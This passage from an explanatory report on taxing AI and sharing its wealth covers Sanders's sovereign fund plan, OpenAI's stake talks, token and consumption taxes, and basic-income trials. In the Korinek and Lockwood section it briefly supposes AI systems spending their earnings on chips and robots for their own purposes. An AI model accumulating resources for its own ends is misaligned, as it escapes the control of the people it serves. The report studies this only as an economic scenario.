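The source of the $350 billion is much less clear. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Other investors would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Nvidia and Alphabet, two of the most profitable companies in the world, together made about $300 billion before tax in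 their latest full years, and much of Alphabet's profit came from advertising. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a critical essay in the newsletter Slightly Wonky, estimates that a 5% payout is roughly ten times what technology shares usually yield. At a tenth of the promised rate, each American would get about $100 a year. Cameron also doubts the $7 trillion figure, because investors would pay less for companies whose biggest owner wants the power to slow them down. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, will bear any loss in value. The government would have invested nothing, but if share prices halved, a 5% payout would halve too.

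Congress could let the fund sell 5% of its shares each year. That would raise cash even if the companies paid no dividends, but the fund's stake would fall from 50% to below 25% in about 14 years, and its voting power would shrink too. Cameron concludes that the government cannot both control the companies and spend the proceeds. That fairly describes AI companies now, which spend heavily to keep up with each other, but an owner of a mature company that pays large dividends can spend them and keep its votes.

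### Smaller and voluntary stakes

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American Equity Fund closer to Sanders's scale. It would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, and private land at 2.5% of its value, payable in dollars. If a company handed over 2.5% of its shares each year, its original owners would have half left after about 27 years. Altman estimated that every adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, but Congress never took up the idea.

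OpenAI's current proposal is far more modest than Altman's 2021 tax. In April 2026 the company called for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same fraction into a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. His 2021 tax would have taken that much in about two years.

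The table compares these stakes, using OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and the values behind Sanders's $7 trillion estimate.

| | 5% of OpenAI | 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | 50% of the same companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the public's shares | $43 billion | $700 billion | $7 trillion |
| Shares per American | $125 | $2,050 | $20,500 |
| Yearly payment if the fund pays out 5% | $6 | $100 | $1,020 |
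| Yearly payment if it pays out 0.5% | $0.60 | $10 | $100 |

If the fund owned 5% of the companies, the payment would be only a token amount unless the companies became many times more valuable, which is the outcome the fund is meant for.

President Donald Trump has encouraged the idea without settling on a plan. On 5 June 2026 he said the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public partners in "this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. When TIME (2026) asked him about a national share on 28 September, he answered "I might", according to Cameron. Cameron also cites a news report that Altman had privately rejected the 5% plan.

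None of this had produced a fund by December 2026. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven points out that an executive order cannot create one. OpenAI's plan might also need an act of Congress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Congress had passed neither a law for a voluntary fund nor Sanders's bill, which Roll Call judged unlikely to pass while Republicans were in control.

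Donations of shares have got further. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist, campaigned for "Trump accounts", investment accounts for children that the government launched on 4 July 2026. He told Fortune (2025) that they could attract large gifts, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions them as a possible place to put AI companies' shares. Hoffman's *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, has pledged $320 million of her own stock, or one share worth about $165 for each of some two million children. This shows that shares can reach families without a new institution, but it is one executive's gift and doesn't oblige any company to contribute.

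### Owning a share or receiving a payment

Universal basic capital (UBC) means giving everyone a stake in productive assets, rather than a basic income. Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels of the Berggruen Institute, a California think tank, have promoted the idea for years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested "universal capital accounts" as one possible response if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

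Suppose one person receives $1,000 a year from the government and another owns $20,000 of AI shares that pay 5%. Both get $1,000 in the first year. If the companies' value and dividends triple, the owner gets $3,000 a year and has $60,000 in shares, while the other person still gets $1,000 until politicians vote for more. If the companies fail, the owner has nothing. Ownership therefore protects people well if AI companies take a growing part of national income, but it is a poor guarantee of a minimum income.

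The protection also depends on who holds the shares. Alaskans don't personally own any of the shares in their state's fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents get only what the legislature approves. Politicians would find it harder to take back shares held in personal accounts, but the account owners may sell too soon. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable firms. Trump accounts largely avoid this by locking the money away until a child is about 18.

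In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, proposed a Citizens' Wealth Fund in 2018 that would have given people £10,000 at 25. The money would have come from several sources, including a tax of up to 3% that companies would pay by issuing shares. Britain has not adopted the plan. The Labour politician Liam Byrne made a similar case for spreading ownership in his 2024 book *The Inequality of Wealth*.

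### The state as shareholder and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company profits when the company grows. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Officials might therefore hesitate to delay a product that supports the share price. DeHaven adds that the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them.

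The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a larger share than a 5% stake would give it. But the tax applies to all profitable companies, while a stake in OpenAI would give officials a reason to favour it over its rivals. Equal contributions from every developer, as Altman suggests, would reduce that favouritism, but officials would still have a reason to regulate the whole industry lightly. Norway avoids much of this problem because its fund owns shares in companies that other governments regulate.

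The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the public to hold a stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. News of the 5% talks came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, but the talks had reportedly been going on for more than a year, so the delay cannot explain how they began. The public would have little to lose if a company gave its shares without conditions, but if the company got lighter rules in return, Americans would be giving up protection for a stake worth about $125 per person.

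Sanders wants the opposite, a public owner that uses its votes to restrain the companies. Shareholders elect directors but do not normally vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would have to replace a board or threaten to. Half the votes would probably be enough, since other investors rarely all vote the same way. But those investors could sue directors who gave up profits for the public's sake.

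Cameron asks why a government that wants to regulate AI would not do so directly. Ordinary rules would also cover small and foreign companies, which the commission's votes would not affect. Sanders could answer that Congress has been slow to write such rules, and that an owner can act on a danger lawmakers did not foresee. But each new president would gradually fill the commission with new members, who could use their power to block a dangerous model but could also press a company to change what its chatbot tells voters.

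### Taking stock from private owners

Opponents would surely challenge a compulsory transfer in court. They could argue that it violates the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. But the bill calls the transfer an excise tax, and courts do not usually treat taxes as takings. Opponents could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. No modern federal tax has left the government owning half of a company, so it is hard to predict how courts would rule, whereas a voluntary gift avoids both problems.

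The tax could also discourage investment. An investor might consider putting $10 million into a start-up, with a 10% chance that the stake will be worth $150 million. The expected value is $15 million, so the investment makes sense. If the fund takes half the shares of every company that succeeds, the expected value falls to $7.5 million and the investor declines. Although each company is taxed only once, the tax applies to every new company that succeeds. If success would make the stake worth $400 million, the investment would still make sense after the tax. The damage therefore depends on how much of the reward is economic rent.

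Norway's experience offers some reassurance, because oil companies kept investing after the country added a special oil tax in 1975, when they had already found oil and prices had soared. But companies can deduct their costs when calculating the tax, so the state shares the expense of exploring as well as the profits. Sanders's fund would take half of each successful company without sharing the cost of trying to build one.

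Sweden is a less encouraging example. In 1976 the union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds that unions would control. Employers fought the plan for years. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s. A public stake may not outlast the next change of government if much of the country regards it as confiscation.

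### People outside the United States

Sanders says that because AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, its wealth "must benefit humanity", but his payments would go only to Americans. If a $7 trillion fund were divided among all 8.2 billion people in the world, each share would be worth about $850, and a 5% annual payout would give each person about $43 a year. The Windfall Clause, which also allows firms to pay in shares, could send money to other countries.

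Countries with no large AI companies of their own can buy stock in foreign ones, even though they cannot tax it. Nvidia and Microsoft are among the largest holdings of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, so Norwegians already share in the boom. Only governments with savings to invest can do this, which excludes most of the countries that need the money.

### What Americans think

The polling firm Verasight asked about the plan in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted on 18 and 19 June, just as Sanders released his bill. Half the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of these 849 people, 69% supported the proposal, 21% strongly and 48% somewhat. Support was 64% among the 841 people who read the same question with Sanders's name in it, but with samples of this size, the gap could be due to chance.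 Even with his name attached, 48% of Republicans were in favour.

The question probably overstates firm support. It offered no "don't know" option and mentioned no cost or objection, and most supporters chose "somewhat". The same survey also asked whom people trusted to judge a model's safety. That question let people say they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, and 56% did. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate poll from the same month, in which people could pick any AI policies they wanted from a list. The most popular choice, at 39.9%, was a plan to tax AI and pay the public a dividend.

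## Taxing AI to pay for a basic income

Plans for a universal basic income (UBI) usually rely on taxes because a tax can raise cash in its first year, while a public fund pays out little until the companies it invests in pay dividends.

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about three fifths of the $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in fiscal 2025. AI companies are far too small to cover it. Nvidia and Alphabet together had sales of about $620 billion in their latest full years, and their entire pre-tax profits of roughly $300 billion would fund the payments for about five weeks. A year of OpenAI's sales, at the late-2026 rate of about $50 billion, would cover less than one week.

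The net cost would be lower. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax adds to the gross cost but not to the net cost. If a third of adults repaid the full amount in tax and the payments replaced $400 billion of existing benefits, the net cost would be about $1.7 trillion. But people who lost those benefits would gain less than $12,000, and some of the poorest might gain nothing.

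### What each tax falls on

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, and notes who would pay them. Those who pay a tax may pass its cost on to others.

| Tax | What it falls on | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | AI chips and data centres, or their use | Their owners at first, then AI users as firms build less |
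| Token tax | The text or data that AI models process for customers | Mostly users, through higher prices |
| Robot tax | Machines that employers own | Employers and their customers |
| Corporate profits tax | Profits of all companies | Shareholders, and to a disputed extent workers |
| Capital income tax | Dividends, interest and gains on shares | Savers and investors |
| Consumption tax | Household spending | Everyone, in proportion to spending |

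Who bears a tax on AI depends largely on competition. If an AI company charges $20 for a subscription and barely covers its costs, a $2 tax on each sale forces it to raise the price. But if the government taxes the profits of a company that earns large economic rents, the most profitable price stays the same. The company has no reason to change it, so the shareholders pay the tax.

### The case for taxing spending

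Most rich countries rely heavily on taxes on work. If AI pushed the labour share down to 10%, even a 100% tax on wages would raise less than 10% of national income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what could replace these taxes. They first consider an economy in which machines do most of the work but people are still the consumers. In that economy, they would rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax (VAT).

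Their main reason is that a steady consumption tax does not discourage saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 5% by saving it for a year. If the tax takes a fifth of all spending, the money buys $80 of goods now or $84 next year, so waiting still brings 5% more. Under a 20% tax on investment income, the money buys $100 of goods now or $104 next year, so waiting brings only 4% more. A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth, which buys less once the tax begins.

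American households spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so a tax that added 15% to every price would cover the gross cost of a basic income. A person who buys goods worth $40,000 would pay $6,000 in tax and receive $12,000, while one who buys goods worth $200,000 would pay $30,000. But governments usually exempt much of this spending, and if they taxed only half of it, the rate would have to be 30%. The tax would also take little from billionaires who spend little and keep the rest of their money in shares, which give them power over companies.

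Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI only when someone uses it as a final service, such as a household's AI tutor. A bakery that plans its deliveries with AI would pay no tax on that use. It is better to tax the bread, because a tax on the bakery's AI would push it towards a less efficient method, and the taxes would add up if the flour mill used AI too.

This rule is sound for raising money, but it leaves most of the AI that replaces workers untaxed, because employers are the ones using it. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing this AI could also steer firms towards technology that makes workers more productive. They think this would stop working once human labour had lost most of its value.

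A consumption tax would fail if AI systems spent most of what they earned on more chips and robots for their own purposes, because no person would consume that output and it would go untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare setting the rate to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. At that rate, a tax on $100 trillion of AI-held capital would raise $4 trillion a year.

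The 4% figure rises to about 11% when Korinek and Lockwood assume that people are less willing to postpone consumption and that AI capital yields 20% a year. They also assume that AI systems powerful enough to run most of the economy would pay their taxes.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore leave compute and robot taxes mainly for that later stage, because imposing them earlier would discourage investment. They think token taxes on final users suit the first stage. They make an exception for rents, including those of chipmakers, which governments could tax heavily without reducing investment, although it is hard to tell rent from a fair reward for risk. They see sovereign wealth funds and windfall clauses as useful preparation, because both would bring in more if AI boomed, just as revenue from taxes on wages fell. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, and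 Anthropic had no input into the paper.

### Scarce chips and plentiful software

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September, are more sceptical of token taxes. They describe the economy with one formula:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Production requires both physical capital, such as buildings, chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. While AI is only a tool, human thinking stays scarce and earns a large share of income. If AI learns to do all human work, its owners can copy it onto every available machine. Hardware then becomes the scarce input, and hardware owners collect nearly all the income.

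A simple version of the formula shows how this affects tax revenue. In this version, hardware and thinking earn equal shares when they are equally plentiful.

| Thinking per unit of hardware | Hardware's share of income | Most a 20% token tax could raise | Raised by a 20% tax on hardware income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% of national income | 10% of national income |
| 10 | 91% | 1.8% | 18% |
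| 100 | 99% | 0.2% | 20% |

A token tax helps at first, especially because fewer people own AI software than own other capital, but its benefit fades over time. A tax on capital keeps raising money, and shared ownership keeps paying people directly.

The result requires hardware to stay scarce. Robots might build robots and chip factories, and if hardware grew as fast as the supply of thinking, its share would stop rising. Growiec and colleagues themselves assume in their baseline that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. In their formula, that would hold hardware's share steady below 100%.

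They also assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with the only model good enough for a certain job could charge far more than that, even if copying the model cost it very little. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes a computer simulation in which the lasting profit goes to the owners of AI models, as licence fees worth about an eighth of national output. Today's profits seem to go more to hardware, since Nvidia earns a fortune and OpenAI loses money. But Nvidia designs chips and pays other firms to make them, so much of its profit is probably rent from designs that few rivals can match.

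Growiec and colleagues write that an equal payment does not by itself reduce inequality, which is true of absolute gaps but not of relative ones. If one person earns $20,000 and another $200,000, giving each $12,000 leaves them $180,000 apart, but the richer person now has 6.6 times as much instead of ten times. The absolute gap also narrows if the richer person pays more of the tax that funds the payment.

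### Token taxes for countries without AI companies

The best argument for a token tax is that it lets a country tax AI it does not own. *Position*, a conference paper from Oxford (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), proposes collecting the tax where the customer is. If a million Kenyans each paid an American company $20 a month, a 10% tax would give Kenya $24 million a year. The company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centres, as it might with a compute tax.

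But poorer countries may lose income in ways this tax would miss. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank buys its tokens in the United States, so the Philippines collects nothing. Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use, so the United States would collect nothing either.

Collecting the tax would also be hard. AI companies count their own tokens and could under-report them. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the count, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback, but they concede that neither method is ready. Firms that run free models on their own computers buy no tokens, so the tax would miss them.

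Critics of a fixed charge per token point out that prices have been falling so fast that any charge would soon be either crushing or trivial. Irwin and colleagues avoid this problem by taxing a percentage of the price, but that weakens one of their arguments for taxing tokens rather than raw computation. They argue that a compute tax would raise less as models become more efficient, because the same work would take less computation. If efficiency also lowers the price of tokens, a percentage tax on them would raise less too.

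A tax on AI computation would have to define what counts as AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) ask whether the electricity used to run a search engine should count if the searches later help to train a model. A broad definition would also tax ordinary computing, while a narrow one would give companies a reason to relabel what they do.

Wossnig's simulation offers some support for taxing AI where customers use it. When foreigners own the AI, ordinary corporate taxes and taxes on robots, compute or tokens largely miss the licence fees that flow abroad. A levy on revenue earned in the country, or on the payments as they leave, reaches them. The percentage tax that Irwin and colleagues propose seems closer to such a levy than to a token tax. The main obstacle may be political, since the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services.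 Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, which would make retaliation costlier.

### Could AI profits cover the bill?

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how capable AI would have to be for its profits to fund a UBI without new taxes. Paying each American adult $1,000 a month, a total of 11% of national output, would require AI to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. AI would reach that level between 2028 and 2052, depending on the pace of progress.

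The model assumes that no new jobs appear and that machines can do 42% of tasks. Operating costs take about 60% of AI's gross profits, and the government gets 14.5% of the remainder, roughly the federal tax rate that American companies actually pay.

On these figures, the government would receive 14.5% of the 40% of AI's gross profits left after operating costs, or 5.8% of the gross. Even if gross profits were all of national income, that would cover only about half the cost of the basic income, and no increase in productivity could close the gap. Nayebi's formula reaches its threshold only by letting AI's share of national income rise to about 190%, which is impossible. With the same operating costs, the government would need 27.5% of the remaining profits if AI earned all of national income, and 55% if it earned half.

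Nayebi also finds that monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund because it raises AI profits. But customers would supply those profits through higher prices, so the public would fund part of its own basic income.

### What cash does to work

Acemoglu and Johnson would rather create good jobs than pay a basic income, and many people worry that such payments would discourage work. The largest recent American test began in late 2020. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people chosen by lottery, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. All the participants were aged 21 to 40, had low incomes and lived in Texas or Illinois.

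The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. They were also two to four percentage points less likely to have a job, depending on the version of the analysis. Their incomes excluding the payments were about $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower, though with the payments they were still some $10,000 a year better off.

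Alaska's yearly dividend is smaller, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, but it is permanent and goes to almost everyone. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began in 1982. They found no clear effect on total employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason for the lack of a clear effect on total employment is that Alaskans spend much of the money locally, which creates jobs and offsets any wish to work less. A trial that pays 1,000 people scattered across two states cannot detect that job creation.

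Neither study shows what would happen if AI made jobs scarce, because people in both could usually find work if they wanted it. If ten people were competing for every job and one stopped looking, somebody else would take the job and output would hardly fall. The studies also don't test the effects of the taxes needed to fund a basic income. OpenResearch used donations and Alaska uses oil wealth, whereas $3.2 trillion in new taxes could affect work and investment far more than the payments do.

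### Proposals and laws in 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for higher taxes on AI's winners since January, when he warned billionaires that without a good tax they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", according to Fortune (2026). In June, he suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. Americans make roughly $1 trillion to $2 trillion in gains from selling assets in a typical year, so even a 100% tax on those gains would not fund $1,000 a month for every adult.

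Anthropic's own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more cautious. It sets out responses to unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level. The first two rely on measures like retraining, wage insurance and expanded unemployment benefits. Only the third calls for new sources of tax revenue, and it doesn't specify a tax. However, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic首席经济学家：AI或让劳动收入占比暴跌，未来要征“Token税”？* reports that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, has floated a token tax that would work like a carbon tax to discourage excessive automation. A tax with that purpose would have to cover business use, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt.

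Three Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a more specific bill in August. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. At OpenAI's current sales, 3% would raise about $1.5 billion, or less than $6 a year for each American adult. The sponsors would spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care rather than a basic income.

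Congress had passed no tax on AI by December 2026. President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips in January, but the money does not go to households. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first of its kind in America. It falls on all the computing in a data centre, whether or not it involves AI. South Korea's policy, often called the world's first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation.
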